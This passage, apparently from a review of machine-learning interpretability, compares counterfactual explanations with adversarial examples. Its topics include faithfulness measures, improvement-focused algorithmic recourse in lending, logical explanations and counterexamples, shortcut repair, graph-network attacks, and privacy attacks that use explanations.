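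*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) goes further and uses no classifier. Its method learns from two sets of medical images, such as those of healthy people and patients. It separates what the sets have in common from what is specific to each, and makes a counterfactual by swapping only the specific part. He and Gori see it as an advantage that a classifier's biases have less effect on the result. However, the method would return the same image whichever classifier a hospital used. It can show how patients' images differ from those of healthy people, but not whether a particular classifier bases its diagnosis on that difference.

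Bender and colleagues argue that a poor-quality picture that correctly shows what the classifier uses is better than a high-quality one that does not. On this view, a counterfactual that looks like an attack may be the better explanation.

### Faithfulness to what the model has learned

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, developed this idea into a definition and a search method, ECCCo. They first used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7 for a simple digit classifier with more than 90% accuracy. The search of Wachter and colleagues returned an image almost identical to the original. A method by Schut and colleagues returned what looked like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the latent code of a variational autoencoder, returned a much more convincing 7. The classifier labeled all three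 images as a 7 with high confidence, so its output gives no reason to prefer one as an explanation.

Altmeyer and colleagues therefore distinguish two standards:

- A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from the real distribution of inputs in the new class.
- A counterfactual is faithful if it could have come from the distribution of inputs in that class that the model itself has learned.

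A classifier does not normally generate inputs, so Altmeyer and colleagues use the model's scores to draw examples from the second distribution. They define the energy of an input as minus the model's raw score for the new class, and treat low-energy inputs as typical of what the model has learned about that class. To draw an example, they start from a random input and repeatedly take a small step that lowers the energy, adding a little random noise each time. The examples for "7" might look like sevens if a digit classifier is well trained, or like static if it is fragile. The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual is its average distance from these examples, and its implausibility is again its average distance from real cases.

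The search itself does not need to draw examples, because it can lower the energy of the counterfactual directly:

> minimise classification loss + λ₁ · distance + λ₂ · energy + λ₃ · ambiguity

The first two terms are the same as in an ordinary counterfactual search. The ambiguity term comes from conformal prediction, a technique that uses held-out data to list the classes an input could reasonably belong to. The penalty grows with the length of the list. With the tilted classifier in the stroke example, lowering the energy mainly means brightening the corner pixel, so the counterfactual would look wrong but would reveal the classifier's flaw.

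The table compares ECCCo with two other searches on tabular data. The ordinary models are ensembles of standard networks. The joint energy models are ensembles of networks trained both to classify cases and to generate realistic ones. Lower figures are better.

| Data and model | Search | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing, ordinary | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| California Housing, ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
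| California Housing, ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Give Me Some Credit, ordinary | Wachter | 4.10 | 0.95 |
| Give Me Some Credit, ordinary | REVISE | 4.09 | 0.63 |
| Give Me Some Credit, ordinary | ECCCo | 3.84 | 2.13 |
| California Housing, joint energy | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| California Housing, joint energy | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| California Housing, joint energy | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

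With the ordinary models, plausibility and faithfulness conflicted. REVISE produced by far the most plausible counterfactuals but was hardly more faithful than the basic search, whereas ECCCo was the most faithful and the least plausible. With the joint energy model, REVISE and ECCCo were equally faithful and almost equally plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo returns plausible counterfactuals only if the model has learned what realistic cases look like. An implausible result then suggests a problem with the model, and the remedy is to train a better one, which became the aim of *Counterfactual Training*.

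The evidence for ECCCo's greater faithfulness is weaker than the evidence for the conflict. ECCCo's search lowers the same energy that the researchers use to draw their examples, so it should do well on their measure. With the ordinary models, it also beats the basic search by only 6% to 9%. On the digits, the figures for the simple classifier all lie between 0.243 and 0.248, although the pictures look very different.

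The definition itself also has a weakness, because for ordinary classifiers the measure partly reflects differences that never affect a decision. A classifier with several classes computes probabilities from the differences between its raw scores. Adding the same amount to every class's score for a given input would therefore change the energy but not the probabilities. As a result, two classifiers could agree completely on every possible input and still have different faithful counterfactuals. Srinivas and Fleuret found that classifiers' gradients can also change in this way without affecting the probabilities. The problem is smaller for joint energy models, because their training also depends on the energy.

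Running the search both with and without the generator is a simpler check that avoids this problem. In the stroke example, the unrestricted search changes the corner pixel and the restricted one changes the stroke. The first result is an adversarial example and the second looks like an explanation, but an engineer needs both to see that the classifier uses strokes correctly and that a single bright pixel can override their effect.

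## Whether acting on a counterfactual changes the real outcome

A counterfactual can be realistic and faithful to the model and still be bad advice. Suppose a bank tells an applicant, "You would have got the loan with €1,500 more in savings." The bank can check this by running the model again. But the applicant can easily take it to mean that they will be able to repay the loan if they save €1,500 more, which is a claim about the world that running the model cannot test. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) uses "acceptance" for a change in the model's decision and "improvement" for a change in the real outcome that the model is meant to predict.

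### Borrowed savings

Suppose that income determines both how much people save and how likely they are to repay a loan. Savings are normally a quarter of yearly income, and every €1,000 of income adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of repayment. A bank's model estimates that chance from savings alone. It has learned from past loans to add 10 points for every €1,000 saved, which is correct for anyone whose savings are a quarter of their income. The bank approves applicants whose estimated chance is at least 75%.

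An applicant with an income of €24,000 and savings of €6,000 gets an estimate of 60%, so the bank refuses her. She could reach the required €7,500 in two ways:

| Action | Income | Savings | Model's estimate | Real chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €24,000 | €6,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Borrow €1,500 and deposit it | €24,000 | €7,500 | 75% | 60% |
| Raise income by €6,000 | €30,000 | €7,500 | 75% | 75% |

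The real chance after borrowing would probably be below 60%, because she would have another debt to repay.

The model receives the same input in both cases. The borrowed deposit has the effect of an adversarial example, because a small change leads the bank to approve a loan that it should refuse by its own standard. Unlike the applicant who invents two extra pets, she has told the truth, since the money is in her account. She may not have meant to trick anyone either, as she was only making up the €1,500 shortfall the bank had told her about. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, avoid the word "gaming" because people can follow a recommendation in good faith without changing their real chances.

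Fokkema and colleagues distinguish two extreme cases. In the compliant case, people who change their features become like those who already had the new features. In the defiant case, their chances of each outcome stay the same. The test in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* takes the true label of a changed input from similar real cases, so it in effect assumes compliance. People with €7,500 in savings normally have a 75% chance of repaying, so the borrowed deposit would pass this test if savings were among the features compared.

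### Gaming and improvement

Research on strategic classification studies how people change their features in response to a classifier. An influential early paper, *Strategic Classification* (2015), treats this as a game in which an institution chooses a classifier and people then respond. It defines gaming as the use of methods that break no rules but give someone an unintended advantage, and it looks for classifiers that stay accurate when people do this. Much of the later work did not distinguish between changes that affect only the classifier's decision, such as a loan applicant depositing borrowed money, and changes that also affect the real outcome, such as a pay rise that makes repayment more likely.

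Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separated the two by their effects. Gaming changes the prediction but not the true outcome *Y*, while improvement changes both. To judge a whole classifier, they calculate:

> improvement = average *Y* after people respond to the classifier − average *Y* before

A classifier encourages improvement if people's responses to it improve their real outcomes, and otherwise it encourages gaming. For example, a company might screen software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing teaches people to program, applicants who contribute more become better engineers. If good engineers simply tend to contribute more, extra contributions raise an applicant's score but not their skill. Past data can show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

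Miller and colleagues proved that anyone who can reliably design classifiers that encourage improvement can also work out what causes what. Suppose that A and B are directly related but nobody knows which causes the other. Treat B as the outcome, and suppose people can change A without effort but would find any other change too hard to be worthwhile. A classifier that leads people to improve B exists if A causes B, but not if B causes A, because then changing A has no effect on B. Finding out whether such a classifier exists therefore reveals the direction, and repeating the test for every directly related pair reveals the whole causal graph. The proof assumes that whenever A causes B, some change to A would raise the average of B. Past data alone generally cannot reveal these directions, so a bank cannot separate gaming from improvement by studying its past loans more closely.

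The bank may not have to stop using savings. Miller and colleagues also showed that a classifier based only on non-causal features can encourage improvement if people find changing those features alone harder than changing a cause as well. If the bank counted only money applicants had saved from their salaries over two years, borrowing would no longer work, and earning more might be the easiest way to qualify.

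### Advice that aims at improvement

König and colleagues proposed changing the advice instead of the classifier. They compared three searches for the cheapest action:

> counterfactual explanation: the model accepts the changed input
>
> causal recourse: the model probably accepts the person after the action and its side effects
>
> improvement-focused recourse: *P*(*Y* = 1 after the action, given the person's current features) ≥ γ

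Causal recourse, which Karimi and colleagues developed, takes into account that a pay rise also increases savings. This makes it better at predicting acceptance, but it would still recommend the borrowed deposit if that took less effort. Improvement-focused recourse recommends only actions that have at least a probability γ of producing the desired real outcome. With γ at 75%, it rules out the deposit and recommends the pay rise.

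The bank needs causal knowledge to calculate that chance. If it has an equation for how each variable depends on its causes, it can tailor the estimate to the applicant. If it has only the causal graph, it can estimate the average chance for people who match the applicant on the features that the action does not affect.

The applicant also needs the model to recognise her improvement. König and colleagues proved a guarantee for models whose average score after the action equals the real chance of success. With *t* as the threshold for approval, it is:

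> chance of acceptance ≥ (γ − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The formula follows from the fact that accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most *t*. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average score γ is therefore at most *p* + (1 − *p*)*t*, which can be rearranged to bound *p*. With a threshold of 50% and γ at 95%, at least 90% of people who follow the advice get accepted. The bank in the example has a threshold of 75%, so setting γ at 75% guarantees nothing. To guarantee acceptance for 90%, it would have to set γ at 97.5%, which means an income of €39,000 instead of €30,000. The pay rise to €30,000 works in the table only because the model's estimate is exact.

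König and colleagues tested the three methods on four simulated data sets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. They used simulations because nobody can observe what would have happened if a real person had acted differently. On the three data sets where gaming was possible and took little effort, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse led to almost no improvement. In one of these, which simulated the hiring of programmers, both methods recommended only changes to the applicant's GitHub profile, while improvement-focused recourse recommended a degree or work experience. On the fourth data set, every feature was a cause of the outcome, and causal recourse improved about half of the people, in line with its target threshold of 50%.

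Improvement-focused advice took more effort to follow, but it was more likely to still work when the model changed. Other models of similar accuracy, trained on the same data, often rejected people who had followed the other two kinds of advice, but accepted almost as many of those who had really improved as the original model did. The experiments are good evidence that the method works with a correct causal model. The simulations supplied that model, whereas a bank would have to find one before it could use the method.

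### When many people follow the advice

Banks retrain their models, and applicants who follow counterfactual advice can change the training data. If half of the people with €7,500 in savings have borrowed €1,500 of it, the average chance of repayment at that level falls from 75% to 67.5%. A retrained model will then refuse everyone at that level, including those who really earn €30,000.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, simulated the effect of people following recommendations by retraining models on data in which such people made up a third of the cases. In a setting based on college grades, the acceptance rate for people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse fell by nearly 80%. For improvement-focused recourse, it did not change in any of the settings. The researchers made gaming the model easier than improving,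 so the size of the fall is not a forecast for real lenders.

They also found that advice to change a real cause can fail. In one of their examples, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified for a job, so the company accepts all of them. Among applicants without a degree, GitHub activity perfectly predicts who is qualified, and the company rejects those who are not. If the rejected applicants then get degrees, only 18% of them become qualified, because their lack of activity was a sign that they work less well on their own. Once these applicants make up a fifth of the training data, the share of degree holders who are qualified drops to 43%, and the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree. Improvement-focused recourse based only on the causal graph would have estimated their chance of becoming qualified with a degree at 55%.

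Fokkema and colleagues argue that recourse can increase errors even when everyone complies. Refusing a loan to someone with a 10% chance of repaying is a mistake one time in ten. If she improves just enough to reach a threshold of 50%, approving her is a mistake half the time. In a simulated example with two equally common classes, the error rate rose from about 12% to 31% when people really improved and to 50% when they did not. On census data, the error rate rose for most combinations of model and search method, in one case from 16% to 38%, but fell for one combination from 15% to 5%.

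They conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial, but their measure counts only the lender's mistakes. A person whose chance of repaying has risen from 10% to 50% is better off in that respect, even though the lender is now less certain whether she will repay. The result is a stronger argument against advice that takes people only as far as the decision boundary than against giving advice at all.

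Lenders can also anticipate the advice. If the bank expects every refused applicant to borrow €1,500, it can raise the required savings to €9,000. The same people still get loans, but they have to borrow €1,500 first. Fokkema and colleagues proved that if people's real chances of repaying do not change and the lender can shift its boundary like this, recourse does not make the lender's decisions more accurate and only burdens everyone. If people do improve, the shift can reduce errors, but some customers then have to improve to get a loan they would have got before.

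A lender that knows the causal graph can design its model and its advice together. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeatedly simulated how people would respond to a model's recommendations and retrained the model on the results. They used partly artificial loan data and records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. After people responded, the retrained models made smaller errors than an ordinary model, and the advantage grew as the responses became stronger. In one test, nobody could change their savings directly, but savings still changed substantially because people changed things that affect savings, as with the pay rise in the table. The outcomes were again simulated, so the study does not show whether real clients would have repaid.

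Checking for cheating may also help. In simulations in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), institutions that offered recourse and tried to detect cheating could lead users to improve fully instead of faking.

Real improvement may not be enough when people compete for a limited number of places. If a bank has money for only 100 loans and all applicants raise their incomes, the income needed for a loan rises too. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, therefore proposes choosing who receives recommendations and what score each person should aim for. Individual targets can make the advice more reliable, but following it then takes more effort.

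### Contesting a rule and defining gaming

Some applicants don't need to improve. Suppose another applicant earns €32,000 but has saved only €6,000 because she supports her parents. Her real chance of repaying is 80%, but the model estimates it at 60%. She already meets the bank's standard, so improvement-focused recourse offers her no recommendation. If she borrows €1,500 and deposits it, the bank approves her, and this time the decision is right. She has gamed the model as Miller and colleagues define gaming, because the deposit did not change her chance of repaying, but her new application is not an adversarial example under Freiesleben's definition.

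It would be more useful for her to know that the model based its decision on her savings alone, so that she could contest it. König and colleagues accepted this in 2022 and recommended giving people explanations they can use to contest a decision, as well as advice on how to improve. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) raises an earlier problem, which is that recourse usually treats the goal, such as getting credit, as fixed. Advice on how to reach the goal does not help people question it.

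Another objection is that lenders could dismiss any change they dislike as gaming. The 2015 definition allows this because it depends on which advantages the designer intended. Under the stricter causal definition, a bank that wants to predict repayment cannot call a real pay rise gaming just because it would rather lend to fewer people. But the bank still chooses which outcome to predict. If it predicts profit instead, a customer who learns to avoid late fees worsens her true outcome, because the bank earns less from her.

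Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the label "gaming" often carries a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system. They cite Burrell and colleagues, who argue that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to gain some control over a decision rule. König and colleagues also accept that gaming may be justified when a model has a morally questionable task. Institutions can benefit from the label, since fear of gaming is a common reason for keeping credit scoring rules secret. But the interests of institutions and the people they assess do not always conflict. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) finds that people may be better off in the long run with an institution that anticipates their behaviour, even when their short-term gain from gaming would exceed their later loss from it.

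### Working without a full causal model

The most serious practical objection is that causal models are seldom available, as König and colleagues concede. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where several causal graphs fit the same data. In its mortgage example, the data cannot show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents people from saving. The easiest action under each assumption fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt works in either case but takes slightly more effort.

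In a simulation with 20 variables, each recommendation first had to work under every graph that fitted the data. Of 1,000 people, 341 received a recommendation, and it changed the decision for 251 of them (74%). When the requirement was relaxed, 436 people received a recommendation, but it changed the decision for only 184 of them (42%). These figures count changed decisions, so they do not show how many people really improved.

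As with the extra pets, the bank can reject the borrowed deposit without a full graph, as long as it knows that such deposits do not help anyone repay. It could also learn from how people respond. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) develops this approach for decision makers who do not know which features affect the outcome. If applicants who add €1,500 to their savings after a refusal then repay 60% of the time instead of 75%, the bank has evidence that the deposits did not help, but it has to make some bad loans to get that evidence.

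### Whether lenders trick their own models

Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether decision makers trick their own models by issuing counterfactual explanations. Issuing an explanation does not trick the model, because it does not change anyone's data, and the applicant might use it only to contest the decision. The explanation leads to a wrong decision only if someone acts on it and is approved while still falling short of the real standard. This is likely if a bank advises the first applicant to add €1,500 to her savings without asking where the money comes from.

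König and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that a bank commits itself to wrong decisions if it guarantees approval to people who follow such advice, but that without a guarantee, people may go to a lot of trouble and still not get a loan. In their 2025 paper, they advise institutions to recommend only actions that can really improve someone's qualifications. The bank could still explain its refusal separately, by telling the applicant that the model would have approved her with €7,500 in savings but that she would need a higher income to be likely enough to repay. She could then borrow money to reach that amount and get the loan, so the bank would have to check where new savings came from.

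## What inputs that flip a decision reveal about a model

Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples both show how a model actually behaves. Telling an applicant that €7,500 in savings would have got her the loan may be poor advice, but it is true of the bank's model. Similarly, if an invisible change makes a network label a panda "gibbon", the network does treat the two pictures differently, whether or not a person can see why. Many other kinds of explanation, such as a heat map of important pixels or a simple model that imitates a complicated one, are approximations and can be wrong about the original model.

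A baffling counterfactual may therefore be an accurate explanation of a poor model. If a few stray dots make a digit classifier label a 0 as a 5, the counterfactual correctly shows what would change the output, and the fault lies with the classifier. Research on non-robust features strengthens this argument, because it suggests that some changes that look like noise exploit patterns the model learned from real data.

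Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, take the opposite view, writing that an adversarial example "does not provide any information about the concepts on which the model relies", because networks behave unpredictably on inputs unlike real data. The two positions are compatible if they are about different things. A flipped output shows how the model treats two inputs, not how it treats any others. To find out whether the classifier relies on dots, an engineer has to add them to other pictures. The effect is general if the dots turn most 0s into 5s, and a local quirk if they work on only one picture. Realistic counterfactuals need the same check. Jeanneret and colleagues concluded that their classifier relied on high cheekbones only after testing this on new photographs.

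### Guarantees and counterexamples

A result in logic makes it clearer how much a single flipped input says about a model. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proved it for any classifier that gives each input exactly one answer. What they call an explanation is not a counterfactual. It is a guarantee, a set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. For a prediction π, they define:

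- An explanation of π is a minimal set of feature values such that every input with those values gets π.
- A counterexample to π is a minimal set of feature values such that every input with those values gets a different prediction.

"Minimal" means that dropping any value from the set would break the guarantee. Each feature must take its values from a fixed list, so a salary would have to be divided into bands.

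Two sets break each other if they give different values to the same feature. The theorem is that every explanation of π breaks every counterexample to π. If an explanation and a counterexample did not conflict on any feature, some input would match both, and the classifier would have to give that input both π and something other than π.

A bank might approve a loan if the applicant has a steady job and either savings or a guarantor. Approval then has two explanations, "job and savings" and "job and guarantor", and two counterexamples, "no job" and "no savings and no guarantor". The table shows the feature on which each explanation conflicts with each counterexample.

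| Explanation of approval | No job | No savings and no guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Job and savings | Job | Savings |
| Job and guarantor | Job | Guarantor |

Each list can be worked out from the other. Reversing at least one value from every explanation and keeping only the minimal results gives the counterexamples. Reversing "job" breaks both explanations. Otherwise, breaking both requires reversing "savings" in one and "guarantor" in the other. The same procedure turns the counterexamples back into the explanations. With more than two classes, the definition of a counterexample has to be slightly looser than the published one, which requires all matching inputs to get the same other class, because breaking every explanation of π ensures only that the answer is not π.

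Ignatiev and colleagues define an adversarial example as the closest input with a different prediction. That prediction need not be wrong, so the definition also covers what Freiesleben calls a counterfactual. The researchers find this input by taking the counterexample that needs the smallest change and copying all the other values from the original. A customer with a job, savings and a guarantor is one change away from "no job" and two changes away from "no savings and no guarantor", so the closest such input differs only in the job. For refusals, the two lists swap roles. An applicant who has only a guarantor is one change away from "job and guarantor", so the bank can give her the ordinary counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan with a steady job.

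The theorem's reasoning also shows what an adversarial example proves, even if nobody can interpret the example. If changing certain features flips a prediction, every guarantee that covers the original input must mention at least one of those features. Otherwise the changed input would also match the guarantee and keep the original prediction. If changing one pixel stops a network from labelling a photograph "building", the rest of the picture, including its windows and walls, is not enough to guarantee that label. An invisible change to every pixel proves much less, because it shows only that every guarantee must mention at least one pixel.

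Ignatiev and colleagues use each kind of set to search for the other. Their algorithm proposes the smallest set of values that breaks every counterexample found so far, then uses a solver to check whether this set guarantees the prediction. If it does not, the solver returns an input that disproves the guarantee, and the algorithm trims this input to a new counterexample. In the loan example, an algorithm that had found only "no job" would propose "job" as a guarantee of approval. An applicant with a job but no savings or guarantor would disprove this and supply the other counterexample. The next proposals, "job and savings" and "job and guarantor", would both guarantee approval.

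The algorithm was tested on neural networks that distinguish 5s from 6s in MNIST. To keep the problem small, every pixel was either black or white, and only a small patch of each picture could vary. For one picture of a 5, the patch had 20 pixels, and any one of them being black guaranteed the answer "5". The only counterexample therefore reversed all 20, leaving the whole patch white, and the network answered "6". For a picture of a 6 with a patch of 7 pixels, any white pixel guaranteed "6", and only an entirely black patch produced "5".

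MNIST digits are normally white on a black background. If these pictures were too, the changes filled in or erased part of a stroke, and the network's new answers may have been correct. The guarantees are more worrying than the flips, because with 19 of the 20 pixels filled in, the 5 would probably look like a 6 to a person, but the network would still be guaranteed to classify it as a 5. A search for the closest flip would not by itself reveal this error.

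Such guarantees take a lot of computation. Each check is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. The guarantees in the experiment apply only to pictures identical to the original outside the patch.

### Using false counterfactuals to repair a model

Engineers can also learn about a model without guarantees, by collecting many inputs that flip its decision and asking an expert whether each new decision is right. Delzer and Bender tested this approach on classifiers that had learned shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data without causing it, such as a copyright tag that appears mainly on photographs of horses. The researchers compared five ways of repairing such classifiers, including counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a method Bender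 had helped to develop that uses counterfactual explanations.

CFKD depends on a distinction between true and false counterfactuals. Suppose a classifier is trained to recognise smiles, but most of the smiling faces in its data have a bold watermark. If the search changes an unsmiling mouth into a smile, the counterfactual is true. It is false if only the watermark gets bolder, because the classifier's output changes to "smiling" although the person still isn't. By Freiesleben's criterion, a false counterfactual that is close enough to the original is an adversarial example. Delzer and Bender call adversarial examples uninformative, but they are describing changes that take an image outside the range of real data, and they note that adversarial examples can also occur within that range. CFKD's counterfactuals are meant to look realistic and to change a feature the model relies on, so they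 can be informative even when the model misclassifies them.

CFKD uses SCE, the diffusion-based search by Bender and colleagues, to make four counterfactuals for each picture. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then labels each result with its true class. CFKD discards the true counterfactuals, adds the false ones to the training data with their original labels, and retrains the last layer of the network. This is close to adversarial training, since the network learns from changed inputs that fooled it. The main differences are that the changes have to look realistic and that the teacher supplies the label, so nobody has to assume that small changes never alter the true class.

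Delzer and Bender used five sets of images. For four of them, they made a "two-sided" version, in which the shortcut agreed with the class in 98% of images, and a "one-sided" version, in which it was a reliable clue to only one of the classes. Each version had 1,000 images for training and validation, and the rarest combination of class and shortcut feature appeared in only 10 of them. The fifth set, of ovarian follicles, had a natural shortcut, because more mature follicles tend to be larger. The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut feature, so a classifier that relied entirely on the shortcut would score 50%.

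| Task and shortcut | Before repair | Best of the other four methods | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, two-sided | 51.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Brightness of a square, one-sided | 68.1% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling (watermark), two-sided | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Smiling (watermark), one-sided | 59.4% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond hair (gender), two-sided | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Blond hair (gender), one-sided | 76.2% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
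| Cancer in tissue (hospital), two-sided | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital), one-sided | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.4% |
| Follicle maturity (size) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

CFKD had the highest score on six of the nine tasks. On the one-sided smiling task, it raised accuracy for the worst-performing combination from 1.0% to 84.4%. It failed on the one-sided cancer task, where the average stayed the same and accuracy for the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender examined the counterfactuals but could not find the cause, because only a specialist can judge whether a change to a tissue image is true or false.

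In the experiments, the teacher was another classifier rather than a person, and it was trained on balanced data in which the shortcut did not work. The competing methods had no such teacher, so its knowledge may explain part of CFKD's lead. They did receive correct labels for the shortcut feature, which are seldom available in practice. A tool for guessing those labels was too inaccurate to use on four of the nine tasks. CFKD does not need the labels, but it takes a lot of the teacher's time. For each task with 1,000 pictures, a human expert would have had to judge about 4,000 images, at four counterfactuals per picture.

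### Attack methods that find explanations

Attack research can also improve the search for explanations. A graph neural network classifies the items in a network, such as papers connected by citations, using each item's own features and those of its neighbours. Adding or removing links can change its prediction, so a counterfactual explanation may be a short list of such changes. In *ATEX-CF*, Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026) noticed that explanation methods mostly remove links, while attacks mostly add them.

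In the ATEX-CF example, a model approves a loan if the applicant has an income above 5 and more than three connections in a social network. Alice has an income of 6 and exactly three connections. Removing connections can't help her, so a method that only deletes them finds no explanation. Adding one would get her the loan. An unrestricted search might suggest a connection to a billionaire, whereas ATEX-CF looks for a more ordinary one. ATEX-CF does not assess whether the new connection would make Alice more likely to repay.

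ATEX-CF takes candidate links to add from GOttack, an existing attack, and can remove any link near the item whose prediction it is trying to flip. It then searches for a set of at most five changes that flips the prediction. The search penalises large sets, large proportional changes in an item's number of links, and large changes in how connected an item's neighbours are to each other. Finally, the method drops any change that isn't needed to flip the prediction.

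The table shows how some of the methods performed on Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers. Zhang and colleagues call the share of changed predictions the "misclassification rate", but it does not measure whether the new predictions are wrong.

| Method | Developed for | Predictions changed | Average number of links changed | Plausibility (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | Explanation | 49% | 1.70 | 0.64 |
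| C2Explainer | Explanation | 61% | 1.95 | 0.68 |
| Nettack | Attack | 53% | 5.00 | 0.13 |
| GOttack | Attack | 53% | 5.00 | 0.10 |
| ATEX-CF | Both | 72% | 1.63 | 0.75 |

ATEX-CF came first in 20 of 30 comparisons with nine other methods, across six data sets and five measures. Some of the measures favour it. The plausibility score uses the same two penalties that ATEX-CF minimises, and the attacks always used all five permitted changes because nothing rewarded using fewer. The plausibility score also doesn't account for what the links mean. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an old paper citing a newer one can count as plausible.

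A separate test on Cora gives better evidence that the attack itself is useful. Replacing GOttack's suggestions with random links lowered the share of changed predictions from 69% to 46%, while replacing them with Nettack's lowered it only to 67%. Attacks are therefore good at finding missing links that matter to the model, and a method built for explanation can turn these into shorter and less disruptive changes.

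Zhang and colleagues also propose a more general hypothesis, that the links an attack adds resemble a counterfactual explanation of the original prediction. Their evidence for this is weaker. They compared the added links with an explanation of the prediction after the attack, and found a similarity of 0.80 when the attack succeeded and 0.39 when it failed. But if the added links changed the prediction, we should expect an explanation of the new prediction to include them.

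### Distance as a measure of robustness

The distance to the closest flip may also say something about a model. CERTIFAI, a tool that Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh proposed in 2019, searches for counterfactuals with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines its best candidates. It then turns their distances into a score:

> robustness = average of *d*(*x*, *x′*) over many inputs *x*, where *x′* is the closest counterfactual found for *x*

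A higher score is meant to indicate a more robust model, because fooling it takes larger changes. The score is too high if the search misses the closest counterfactual.

Freiesleben objects that a small distance in tabular data may reflect a correct decision boundary. Suppose people repay a loan if they earn at least €29,000 a year, and the bank's model uses exactly that threshold. An applicant who earns €28,950 lowers the model's score, although the model is right to refuse her and would be right to approve her if she earned €50 more. A much worse model that refused everyone who earned less than €1 million would score much higher, because nearly all applicants would be far from its boundary.

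The score makes more sense for photographs, where an invisible change that flips a correct label always causes an error. When the true label can change over a short distance, a robustness measure also has to account for whether the flips are correct. Delzer and Bender describe one that does, feedback accuracy, which is the share of counterfactuals for which a teacher agrees that the true class has changed. A teacher who knew that people repay from €29,000 would agree with the €50 flip, so it would not count against the bank's model. But feedback accuracy needs a teacher, while CERTIFAI needs only the model and a distance function.

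### What counterfactuals reveal to outsiders

Accurate information about a model is also useful to people who want to copy it or find out whose data it was trained on. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations for these and similar purposes. Counterfactuals are especially helpful for copying a model because each one shows where part of the decision boundary lies, whereas an ordinary answer shows only which side an input is on.

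In one study in the review, a copy trained on 1,000 requests to a model for the Adult census data gave the same answer as the original about 93% of the time. Giving people several varied counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommended, made copying easier because a varied set covers more of the decision boundary. Later studies showed that outsiders can exactly reconstruct some decision trees, random forests and linear classifiers if they receive the closest possible counterfactuals. Freiesleben's requirement that a counterfactual be as close as possible therefore makes it harder for a company to keep its model secret.

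An attacker can also use counterfactuals to infer whether a person's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, for example, learning that someone's record was used would reveal their diagnosis. The attack works when training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records, so that they are farther from their counterfactuals than other records are from theirs. Oksuz and colleagues found that the strength of this signal varies greatly. In a study by Pawelczyk and colleagues, an attack on home-equity credit data with counterfactuals from C-CHVAE correctly identified about 5% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. On two other data sets, several versions of the attack did little better than chance.

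*XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack and reports much higher success rates, up to 0.95. The attack estimates each record's distance from the boundary using either counterfactuals or LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a simple linear model. After an initial calibration, it needs only one request per record. The 0.95 figure is the best result across both kinds of explanation, so it doesn't measure how much counterfactuals typically reveal.

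Some earlier attacks estimated the same distance without explanations. According to Hamdache and colleagues, attackers who could see only the model's answers constructed an adversarial example for each record, which usually took many requests. Attackers don't need to do this search if a service returns the closest counterfactual.

The review concludes that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works, because the risk depends on what the explanation discloses and what the attacker already knows. One defence is to generate counterfactuals with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what an output can reveal about any one record. In one study, this reduced the accuracy of copied models almost to the level that attackers achieved without counterfactuals. However, the noise can also make explanations less useful to the people they are meant for. An applicant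 who is €50 short of approval needs to know the exact gap, but the same precision helps someone trying to copy the model.
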